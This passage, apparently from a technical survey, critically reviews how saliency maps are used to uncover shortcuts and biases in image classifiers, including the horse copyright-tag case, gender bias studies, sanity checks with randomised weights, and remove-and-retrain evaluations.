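The best-known discovery of this kind concerns horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) again compared the Fisher vector classifier and the deep network from *Analyzing Classifiers*. They were almost equally good at recognizing horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well the scores rank pictures with a horse above pictures without one) of 80.5% and 81.6% respectively, so there was no reason to suspect either from its performance.

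For "horse", the deep network's map fell on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map was concentrated in the lower left corner, on a photographer's copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues then searched the PASCAL VOC collection and found similar tags, which the benchmark's creators had not noticed, in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

The researchers tested this inference by editing pictures. When they removed the copyright tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". The saliency map showed where to edit, but the evidence that the tag affects the prediction comes from the edits.

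The copyright tag cannot explain the whole class, because four-fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Many of the pictures without a tag come from riding tournaments, and their saliency maps often highlighted the hurdles.

### Average maps

Averaging the maps for many pictures shows whether the evidence tends to lie in the same place. *Analyzing Classifiers* contains average maps for random samples of 47 to 177 pictures per class. For the Fisher vector classifier, the average map for "boat" was concentrated at the bottom of the picture, where the water usually is, and the one for "horse" at the bottom and in the lower left corner.

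Averaging the maps works here because water and copyright tags each appear in one part of the frame. It is much less informative about features whose position varies. In Lapuschkin and colleagues' example of a network that recognises ships, the map highlighted the wheelhouse in some pictures and the sails or the bow in others, but the average only had a peak in the centre. A network that relied on people on the deck might produce the same average.

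The position of the most salient region can sometimes reveal a bias in the training data. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2019) examines classifiers for microscope images of tissue, one of which had learned from data with a known bias towards the centre. Its saliency map, averaged over 896 image patches, was concentrated in the centre, as the researchers expected. Shifting the training patches at random counteracted the bias and improved the results on other images. The peak in the centre was informative because the researchers could compare it with the average map of a classifier without the bias.

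An average map also doesn't show how many pictures contribute to it. A corner with 0.2 of the average map's mass could have 0.2 in every picture, or 0.4 in half of them and nothing in the rest. Some findings appear only in individual maps. For boats below the horizon, the Fisher vector classifier's maps had negative values on the boats themselves, meaning that the boats lowered the score for their own label, because they hid part of the water.

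### Grouping maps automatically

Looking through thousands of maps is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them:

1. Make a map for every picture of the class.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size and shape.
3. Group the maps that resemble each other, using a standard method called spectral clustering.
4. Estimate how many groups there are, and look at examples from each.

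Spectral clustering treats the maps as points in a network, with strong links between similar maps. It uses these links to compute a list of numbers called eigenvalues, and the number of eigenvalues close to zero indicates how many nearly separate groups there are. If the list began 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.60, the jump after the fourth number would suggest four groups.

The method sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups. In one, the maps fell on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other parts of the riding scene. In the remaining two, they fell on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other, so the number of groups does not equal the number of reasons behind the label. The tag probably formed two groups because squeezing upright and wide pictures into the same shape distorts them differently.

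SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network, whose horse maps had looked sound. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels at their edges. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and one group of "aeroplane" maps highlighted it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

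The method can also miss patterns, because it compares the layout of the maps and not what the pictures show. Maps that highlight a laptop on the left and maps that highlight one on the right could end up in different groups, or in no group that stands out. Someone still has to look at each group and decide what its maps have in common.

### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues inspected salient regions for signs of a gender stereotype and changed the training data in response. They trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures for each word from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same source but reached only 82% accuracy on their test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and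 93% of the nurses were women.

The researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set, and its maps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and the short sleeves of nurses' uniforms.

Selvaraju and colleagues conclude that the first network had learned to use the face and hairstyle to distinguish nurses from doctors. This is plausible as a partial explanation, since labelling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for 85.5% of the original training pictures. But the network must also have used something besides gender. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, that rule would score only 50%. To reach 82% on such a test, the network would have to classify at least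 64% of the female doctors and male nurses correctly, even if it made no mistakes on anyone else.

The published maps cover three photographs, with one map per network for each. The first network had classified one photograph correctly and two wrongly. There is no count of how often the first network's maps fell on a face, so the improvement after retraining is stronger evidence than the maps. Counting the men and women in the training data would have suggested the same remedy, but it was the maps that prompted the researchers to count.

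*Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) returns to doctors and nurses and provides the counts that were missing. As the degree of gender bias increased, so did the number of Grad-CAM maps that showed bias. The researchers also calculated the share of these biased maps that accompanied wrong predictions. That share needs to be compared with the error rate for the other maps, because if the two were equal, a biased map would not help identify which predictions to distrust.

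### Whales and jaguars

Jia and colleagues wanted a network that recognises animals without using the background. They first demonstrated the problem without saliency maps. They trained a network only to distinguish jaguars from killer whales, then tested it on pictures of forest paths and coasts. When they counted "jaguar" as correct for a forest path and "killer whale" as correct for a coast, the network classified 79% of the landscapes correctly. A network trained only on the landscapes classified 88% of the animals correctly.

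They then trained a network to distinguish the animals while penalising any features that helped distinguish the landscapes. Without those features, accuracy on the animals was 64%, compared with 92% for the ordinary network and 50% for guessing.

Jia and colleagues compared maps made without the penalty to maps made with a strong one. For killer whales, the highlighted area moved from the sea to the animal's body. For jaguars, it stayed spread across the picture, with some signs of a stronger response on the animal.

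The three pictures shown of each animal were chosen because their two maps were the least correlated. They can show that a large change is possible, but not that it is typical, since the maps for most of the other pictures may have barely changed. Selecting for change does not guarantee a change in the right direction, so the whale maps are still some evidence. But if each map were equally likely to move towards the whale or away from it, all three would move towards it one time in eight.

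The same selection makes the jaguar result more informative, because even the pictures with the greatest change showed no clear pattern. Jia and colleagues suggest that forest paths poorly match the backgrounds of jaguar pictures, some of which were not taken in a forest, whereas killer whales are always in or next to the sea. That would explain the difference, but they did not test it with better-matched landscapes.

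### Which parts of a face suffice for "female"

Muthukumar and colleagues investigated why commercial gender classifiers make more mistakes on dark-skinned women. They mainly studied a service from IBM. On 1,204 portraits of members of parliament, it correctly classified 82.5% of dark-skinned women and more than 98% of light-skinned women, dark-skinned men and light-skinned men. Before making any saliency maps, they tested two likely explanations.

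The first was skin tone. They lightened the skin of the dark-skinned women by two methods and sent the new pictures to the classifier, which returned a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male). The score changed by no more than 0.1 in 87% of cases with the simpler method and in 77% with the more realistic one. Of 212 women, the simpler method corrected the result for 5 and the more realistic one for 9. When they darkened the skin of 296 light-skinned women, the simpler method led to no errors and the more realistic one led to 2.

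Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin tone has a minimal effect by itself. But the classifier originally misclassified only about 35 of the dark-skinned women, so the more realistic method corrected roughly a quarter of the errors. Skin tone is clearly not the main cause, but it could still be a minor one.

Hair length seemed a more promising explanation, since 29 of 33 misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair. The researchers could not convincingly change a person's hairstyle, so they tested other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair. The gap remained, with one classifier correctly classifying 66% of dark-skinned women and 81% of light-skinned women.

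Cropping shows that a gap can arise without hair, but not that IBM's classifier ignores it. The service's own results are more direct evidence that hair is not the whole explanation, because the gap persists among women with similar hair:

| IBM's classifier | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Short hair | 75% correct | 90% correct |
| Long hair | 92% correct | 99.5% correct |

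Muthukumar and colleagues then turned to contrastive explanations, which search for a small part of a face that is enough to produce the same classification. The method needs access to a network's internals, and IBM's network was closed, so they trained a small substitute on celebrity portraits and applied the method to all 1,204 faces. They had aligned the faces by the eyes, which makes the average maps easy to interpret. The lips, eyes and cheeks were enough for the substitute to classify a face as "female", and the nose and forehead were enough for "male". The lips in the "female" maps often looked pink or red, which they attribute to the make-up that celebrities wear in photographs.

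This is good evidence about the substitute, because it does not depend on a few chosen examples. The researchers also suggest that differences in lips, eyes and cheeks between ethnic groups cause the unequal accuracy. That requires the commercial classifier to use the same features as the substitute, which was considerably less accurate (70.5% for dark-skinned women and 86.8% for light-skinned women). It also requires that the features that are enough for a correct "female" label explain the errors. Maps for the misclassified women alone would have addressed this more directly.

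The researchers edited skin tone but not lips. They could have tested their explanation without access to the internals of IBM's classifier by changing the lip colour in the portraits and submitting the edited images.

### Emotions, clothing and image-text models

In a 2023 study, Wolfe and colleagues used standardised photographs of ten white women, each wearing a black shirt in some pictures and only a black bra above the waist in others. They made Grad-CAM maps for CLIP with prompts such as "a photo of a happy person" and averaged them. The average map covered only the face when the women wore the shirt, and both the face and the chest when they wore the bra. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) overstates this result when it describes CLIP's attention as shifting "from the face to the chest" in pictures of objectified women, because the face remained salient.

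The same women appear with the same expressions in both sets of clothes, so the comparison is well controlled. Wolfe and colleagues infer that CLIP searches the chest for information about emotion. To support this, they would need a map for "a photo of a person", a prompt that doesn't mention emotion. If that map also covers the chest, emotion is not the explanation. The bra might give the network more edges and shapes to respond to than a plain black shirt.

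Their other results give a further reason for doubt. In most of the nine models they tested, CLIP's similarity scores linked anger more closely to the clothed pictures, but happiness showed no consistent effect. Yet the average maps show the same face-and-chest pattern for both emotions. A highlighted chest therefore does not predict whether clothing affects an emotion's score.

Mandal (2024), in *Auditing Imbalance and Bias in Deep Neural Networks for Multimedia Content Analytics*, made Grad-CAM maps for a question-answering system built on CLIP. One picture showed two women, one in a hijab. For the question "Who is the terrorist?", the map was stronger on the side with the woman in the hijab. Mandal infers that cultural clothing can lead to bias.

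The question assumes that somebody in the picture is a terrorist, and the map has to highlight some region whether or not that is true. It might also highlight a hijab for "Who is the teacher?", in which case the word "terrorist" would make no difference. Another example in Mandal's thesis avoids this problem by asking several questions about one picture of a man and a woman. The map highlighted the woman for "gossipy" and "homemaker" and the man for "philosophical" and "programmer". Since the picture stayed the same, the change must come from the words. But this is only one picture, from a Google search, and Mandal chose the words from labels that CLIP had already assigned to pictures of women or men.

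Mandal also has evidence from a much larger sample of 1,260 pictures from image searches in nine world regions. CLIP's similarity to "terrorist" was highest for pictures of women from South-East Asia and from West Asia and North Africa. The map suggests that the hijab is the reason. Comparing the similarity scores of women with and without a hijab from the same region would test this more directly and would not need maps.

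### A more disciplined inspection

Most of the weaknesses in these studies come from how the researchers chose and described the pictures, so better procedure could reduce them. An investigator could look freely at some pictures to form a hypothesis, and then test it on others:

1. Sample pictures at random, separately for correct and incorrect uses of the tag.
2. Fix a list of categories before seeing the new maps, such as "face", "hair", "clothing", "tool", "background" and "unclear".
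3. Cut out the most salient region of each map, using the same threshold throughout, and mix in regions from the maps of other tags.
4. Ask at least two raters to assign a category to each region without knowing the tag, the person's group or whether the tag was correct.
5. Report how far the raters agreed, and how many regions fell into each category, alongside any example pictures.

The sample must be large enough to contain the shortcut. If a copyright tag appears in a fifth of horse pictures, a random sample of three has a 51% chance of missing it. The chance is 11% for ten pictures and about 1% for twenty. Rarer shortcuts need larger samples.

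Hiding the group from the raters is not always possible, because they will often form an opinion about a person's gender if the most salient region is a face. They can still work without knowing which tag the map belongs to.

Simple agreement can be misleading when one category dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement p_o with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

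κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two raters choose between "face" and "not face", and each says "face" for 90% of the regions. They would agree on 82% of regions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, κ is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Comparing correct and incorrect tags helps avoid blaming errors on a region that is just as often salient when the tag is right. Suppose the most salient region for "man" is on a truck in 12 of 100 pictures where the tag is wrong, and also in 12 of 100 where it is right. The tagger may rely on trucks in both cases, but that would not explain why some of its tags are wrong.

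The main studies meet only some of these conditions:

| Study | Pictures behind the maps | Correct and incorrect results compared | Maps counted by what they show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapuschkin and colleagues, horses | Chosen examples, averages and groups | No, but they edited pictures | No, but they counted pictures with a copyright tag |
| Selvaraju and colleagues, doctors and nurses | Three photographs | Yes, one correct and two incorrect | No |
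| Jia and colleagues | Six, chosen for the greatest change | No | No |
| Muthukumar and colleagues | All 1,204, averaged | No | No |
| Wolfe and colleagues | Standardised sets, averaged | Not applicable, as CLIP applied no tags | No |
| Mandal | Individual examples | No | No |

None of the six studies reports using raters who did not know the tag, or measuring agreement about what the maps show. Wolfe and colleagues came closest to fixing the categories in advance, since they expected from the start that the maps would cover women's bodies. Burns and colleagues published counts of the objects on which the maps peaked, and *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* reports both counts and a connection to wrong predictions.

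The extra work would have been modest for some of these studies. Jia and colleagues had 100 test pictures of animals, so two raters could have classified both maps for every picture.

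## Does the map depend on what the tagger has learned?

Overlap scores and inspection both depend on the saliency map reflecting what the tagger learned in training. This is doubtful for some saliency methods, because their maps hardly change when researchers replace the learned weights with random numbers. A map that seems to show reliance on a laptop might therefore look the same for a network that has learned nothing.

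### Random weights and shuffled labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. In the weight randomisation test, they made a map from a trained network, then replaced the network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and remade the map after each step. In another version, they randomised only one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the rest. If a method depends on the learned weights, its map should change. A gradient map is certain to change with the weights for a model that just computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, because the gradient is (w₁, w₂), but for a deep network researchers have to check.

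The label-shuffling test used a second network, trained on the same pictures with the labels randomly reassigned. Such a network can memorise its training pictures (this one got more than 95% of them right), but it does no better than guessing on new ones. A map that explains how pictures relate to labels should differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a large ImageNet network and of small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They shuffled labels only for the small networks.

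| Method | With random weights | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object's outline remains | Signs change, but the digit's shape remains |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

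Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed with random weights.

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than it looks in the table. One of the measures was SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches in two images. Grad-CAM's maps for the ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals on SSIM as the maps from the two methods that failed. That may be partly because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, so any two of them have a lot in common.

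Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results because both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values, so a white digit on a black background keeps its shape even if the gradients are random. When the researchers used absolute values, the rank correlation between old and new maps stayed high, but when they kept the plus and minus signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. An investigator who displays only absolute values therefore discards the signs, the part of the map that depends most on training.

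### Edges can score well on overlap

The maps that failed look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues show how a network with a single layer of filters can produce the same effect. In such a network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter positions around it are active. The pattern of activity is the same across a plain wall but changes at the edge of a sleeve, and so does the gradient. The researchers suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

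An edge map can get a high overlap score. If a woman in a patterned coat stands in front of smooth snow, nearly all the edges in the photograph are inside her box. The mass inside the box would be close to 1 for the tag "woman" and for any other tag, such as "man" or "nurse". Neither an even map nor the image centre would be an adequate baseline here, because the edge map follows the person.

A stricter baseline comes from randomising the tagger's weights and computing the overlap score again with the same method and pictures. In the worked example of the woman and her laptop, the box contained 0.45 of the map's mass, compared with 0.25 for an even map. If the randomised network scored 0.40, only 0.05 of the original score would depend on training.

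Maps that look like edge drawings can still depend on training. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents a method that produces such maps. After the researchers randomised all the weights, the salient regions had an average IoU of only 0.042 with the original ones across 100 ImageNet pictures.

### Replies to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures confounds the weight test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, and a trained network has to use it. Both maps can therefore be right and still match. Many ImageNet photographs also have one centred object. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which pictures researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld say researchers should compare maps across several tasks to separate the effect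 of the network from the effect of the pictures.

Researchers built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each image joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. After training, the maps highlighted only the espresso. Maps from a network with random weights, or from one that had not trained on this task, highlighted both objects. This was true of both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient.

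Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on training, and the weight test alone is not a reason to discard it. But the evidence consists of example maps and gives little reassurance about portraits. A portrait contains one centred person, and a trained and an untrained network may give the same map for such a picture. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that a carefully run test may be too weak to distinguish the existing methods.

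Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should change when the network does, but object to ranking methods by how much it changes. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, they replaced the most salient patches with blurred copies and recorded how much the network's output fell. Guided backpropagation found the important patches better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, although it does much worse in the weight-randomization test.

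One reason for the conflict is noise. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. For two maps of unrelated noise, σ_AB is about zero and so is the factor. A method that returned pure noise would therefore appear to change enormously with the weights and get one of the best possible scores. Pixel gradients are speckled, which gives them an unearned advantage.

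The other reason is that randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, nothing above them can either, so a faithful map should leave out the grass both before and after randomisation. Places with strong activity also tend to stay important. A result that Binder and colleagues prove about random weights implies, for example, that if one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger.

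Randomising one layer barely changes the output of some networks. In a ResNet, skip connections carry part of the signal past each block of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong. They conclude that the weight test should serve only as a pass-or-fail check.

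Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it in two ways. Their smooth test averages the maps of about 50 noisy copies of a picture before comparing, and randomises from the input upwards. Their efficient test doesn't compare the maps place by place. It measures the entropy ξ of each map's values, which is high when the values are spread over many levels, and computes

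(ξ with random weights − ξ with learned weights) / ξ with learned weights

A rise from 2.0 to 2.5, for example, scores 0.25. A higher score is better, because a random network should give a less orderly map.

Both revisions changed the results. With the noise averaged out, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did worse than before, while guided backpropagation's results hardly changed. In the efficient test, guided backpropagation ranked above both, reversing the original finding. But a map of random values, which should come last, sometimes ranked slightly above Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests' reliability, with a maximum of 1. A revised test did best in all 16 comparisons, though no test scored above 0.74.

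Every method tested produced maps that changed to some degree when the weights did, so they all pass the pass-or-fail check that Binder and colleagues recommend. The check can still expose a faulty new method or a programming error, but an investigator can't use it to decide which of the usual methods to trust.

### Changes to the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed only the numbers that stand for brightness. One network received pixel values from 0 for black to 1 for white. A second received the same pictures with 1 subtracted from every value, so that black was −1 and white was 0. The researchers adjusted the second network's first layer to compensate. For a shift m, they set the bias to b₂ = b₁ − w · m, which gives

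w · (x + m) + b₂ = w · x + b₁

The two networks therefore produce the same output and the same pixel gradients for every picture, but gradient × input gives them different maps. Suppose the gradient at some pixel is 0.5. If the pixel is white, its value in the map is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first network and 0.5 × 0 = 0 for the second. If it is black, its value is 0.5 × 0 = 0 for the first and 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 for the second.

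Integrated gradients has the same problem when the baseline is an image of zeros, because zero is black for one network and white for the other. Using a black baseline for both networks removes the difference, but only if the shift is the same across the whole picture. When Kindermans and colleagues added a pattern of boxes to every picture and compensated for it in the same way, the pattern showed up in the maps.

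Integrated gradients can still be useful despite this, since its maps are meant to depend on the baseline. The practical danger is copying a baseline of zeros from one tagger to another that scales its pixels differently. Such shifts shouldn't affect Grad-CAM, because every layer after the first receives the same values in both networks.

Small changes to the picture can also move the map. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) found changes, invisible to people, that shifted the map to a different part of the picture while the network kept its label and nearly the same confidence. This happens because the gradient of a deep network's score changes sharply in many places. If H describes how the gradient changes from point to point, a small change δ to the picture alters the gradient by roughly Hδ. A picture has so many pixels that tiny changes to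 all of them can add up to a large change in the gradient's direction.

Even random noise changed which pixels were most salient. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on a scale that normally runs to 255, in 512 pictures. For each of the three methods they tried, fewer than 300 of the 1,000 most salient pixels, on average, stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the maps, however, changed little. An investigator should therefore be more cautious about the pointing game on a pixel-gradient map, which relies on a single point, than about the mass inside a large box.

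Ghorbani and colleagues attribute this instability to the network rather than to the saliency methods. Each map correctly describes the gradient at its own picture, but the network's gradient differs greatly between two nearly identical pictures. That is a fair defence of the gradient, but a diagnosis of why a photograph received a tag should not depend on noise that nobody can see. People can also deliberately make maps misleading by altering the picture or the network without changing the predictions.

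### Features from other pictures

A gradient map can mark a place where the evidence often appears, even when the evidence is elsewhere in the picture being explained. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, call this feature leakage. They built pictures from two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block held a handwritten digit that determined the label, and the other held a square with two diagonals, which was the same for every label.

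The gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks. When the digit was at the bottom, the top was salient too, because the network had learned from other training pictures to read digits there and remained sensitive to changes in that area. Shah and colleagues prove that this leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task, for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

A reader could easily mistake leakage for reliance on context. If snowboards are usually near the bottom of a photograph, the map for "snowboard" might highlight the snow at the bottom even when the rider is holding the board overhead.

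What a saliency map highlights depends on how the network was trained. When Shah and colleagues trained networks to resist small adversarial changes to their input, the networks' maps highlighted only the digit. A cleaner map after this kind of training may therefore be a real improvement, but it describes a different network from the one that applied the original tags.

### Removing pixels and retraining

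If a map is right, removing the pixels that it ranks highest should destroy information that the network needs. But as with occlusion maps, the network may fail only because the damaged picture looks unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Make a map for every training and test picture.
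2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures. A larger fall means a better map.

When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of each picture's pixels at random, the accuracy of an existing ImageNet network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on similarly damaged pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the original fall came from the unfamiliar appearance of the pictures rather than from missing information.

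With retraining, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than removing pixels at random. SmoothGrad did worse than a single map, although it takes more computing time. Two variants, both of which discard the sign of the map values, did far better than random. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

These results are discouraging for pixel-level maps, but the test also has problems. It evaluates new networks, which may use information that the original network didn't use. Neighbouring pixels are also similar, so if a map marks scattered points on a snowboard, the new networks can infer the removed points from those around them. The map then scores badly even if the original network relied on exactly those points. A map that marks the whole board avoids this problem, but removing the board might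 leave a snowboard-shaped hole that the new networks could learn to recognise.

This test seems to favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to Grad-CAM, which Hooker and colleagues had not tested, using the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Grad-CAM was among the best methods, slightly ahead of the paper's own, but the gap disappeared after the researchers smoothed their maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Grad-CAM's success in this test is therefore weak evidence that it is more faithful.

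Shah and colleagues instead trained one set of networks on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones, then subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A useful ranking should give a positive difference, and a random ranking should give zero. Gradients of ordinary networks passed this test on some datasets and clearly failed it on others, while those of adversarially trained networks passed fairly consistently.

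### Softmax scores and independent tags

For a network that chooses one class, the gradient of a score is not even fixed by the network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this from the softmax formula, which turns the scores f₁, f₂, ... into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

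Let g(x) be any function of the image x, and add it to every score. The factor exp(g) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) exp(fᵢ) / (exp(g) Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)) = pᵢ

The probabilities stay the same for every image. But the gradient of the score is now ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and since g can be anything, the map can look like anything. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with Grad-CAM. After the researchers altered a network without changing its probabilities, the map for a soccer ball moved to the upper left corner of the picture when they computed it from the scores, but stayed in place when they computed it from the probabilities.

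The argument does not carry over to a tagger with a separate yes-or-no output for each tag, where the probability depends only on that tag's own score s:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), or equivalently p / (1 − p) = exp(s)

Adding g multiplies the odds p / (1 − p) by exp(g). The probability therefore stays the same only where g(x) = 0. If it is to stay the same for every image, g must be zero everywhere, and then ∇g is zero too. Suppose the scores for "woman" and "laptop" are 2 and 1, and g is −3 for this picture:

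| | Scores | Softmax probabilities | Independent probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.88 and 0.73 |
| After adding −3 | −1 and −2 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.27 and 0.12 |

The softmax classifier behaves exactly as before, but the tagger, with a threshold of one half, would no longer assign either tag. The tagger's probabilities determine its scores, since s = ln(p / (1 − p)), and therefore its pixel gradients. They don't determine its Grad-CAM maps, because two networks can compute the same probabilities through different feature maps.

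Generative models do have the softmax problem, since they use softmax to choose each word from their vocabulary. The logit for "woman" may include a term g that raises the logits of all words equally. CLIP's similarity scores may have the same problem if an investigator converts them into probabilities over a list of tags. One solution is to make a map for the difference between two scores, such as "woman" minus "man", because g cancels there too.

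None of this proves that ordinary training adds a large g. Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that gradient maps make as much sense as they do. They suggest that the scores also capture, by accident, what pictures of each class typically look like. The maps improved when they trained networks to capture this better and deteriorated when they trained them to capture it less well. If they are right, a gradient map may partly show what is typical of a tag rather than what the network uses to tell it from other tags.

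### When methods disagree

Two methods can highlight different places for the same image, network and tag, and so can one method with two settings. Kindermans and colleagues made integrated gradients maps of the same ImageNet pictures with two different baselines, and the maps visibly differed. Two maps can differ without either being wrong. For example, a gradient map can miss a snowboard because of saturation, while an occlusion map marks it clearly.

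The choice of saliency method matters for a diagnosis. If Grad-CAM highlights a woman's face and an occlusion map highlights her laptop, an investigator who publishes only one map has let the choice of method decide the conclusion. Agreement between methods can also mislead. Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave indistinguishable results in several of Adebayo and colleagues' tests, so matching maps from these two methods provide little more evidence than one map.

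### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks. For vision transformers, researchers have mainly tested their own methods. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) both report that their maps change greatly when the weights are randomized. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. *Playing the network backward* leaves SSIM out of the weight test because of Binder and colleagues' findings.

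Some evidence also supports using gradients inside CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) used them to rank the model's internal components by their contribution to the match between a picture and its label. Switching off the highest-ranked components lowered the match faster than switching off components in random order. This shows that gradients can identify which components matter, but not where in the picture the evidence is.

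A tagger's maps should depend on the tag as well as on the weights. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes a simple test that compares the map for the correct class with the map for another class. *READ* (2026) applies a similar test to a model that classifies videos. Every method passed weight randomisation, but Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, gave nearly the same map for the model's first and second choices, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77. The correlations for the paper's own method were below 0.06. Some similarity is reasonable because the two most likely classes may share evidence, so the method with the lowest correlation is not necessarily the most faithful.

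A related problem is that vision-language models such as CLIP produce maps for prompts that don't match the image. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) tries to suppress these maps. On the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5, a generative model that uses CLIP to process pictures, it reports that a correction to the text vector raised the relevant score only from 73.72 to 73.91, where 100 is perfect. An investigator can check for this problem by making a map for a tag that plainly doesn't apply, such as "snowboard" for the woman at her laptop. If the "snowboard" map resembles the "woman" map, the "woman" map is poor evidence about the "woman" tag.

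## Do saliency maps help people find a shortcut they did not suspect?

Even a map that reflects what the tagger learned may not help the person reading it. An investigator who suspects that a tagger uses a copyright tag can take pictures that contain one and check whether the maps highlight it. Without that suspicion, the investigator has to notice something odd in the maps of whatever pictures are at hand. Researchers have tested both tasks by planting shortcuts in training data, so that they knew what the model had learned, and by asking people to judge models from their maps. Maps often confirm a visible shortcut, although they also produce false alarms, and they are less reliable for discovering an unsuspected one.

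### Markers on fire hydrants

Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, put a small round marker on an upper corner of the bounding box around every fire hydrant and stop sign in COCO. They then trained an object detector on the altered pictures. On pictures without markers, its average precision dropped by 11% for hydrants and 13% for stop signs, while the other categories were unaffected.

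They made the maps with D-RISE, their own occlusion-based method, cropped them around each detected hydrant, then resized and averaged them. The average map had a distinct spot in the upper left corner, where the marker had been in training. Averaging worked because the marker was always in the same position relative to the hydrant. The researchers also knew where to look, and they describe their analysis as retrospective.

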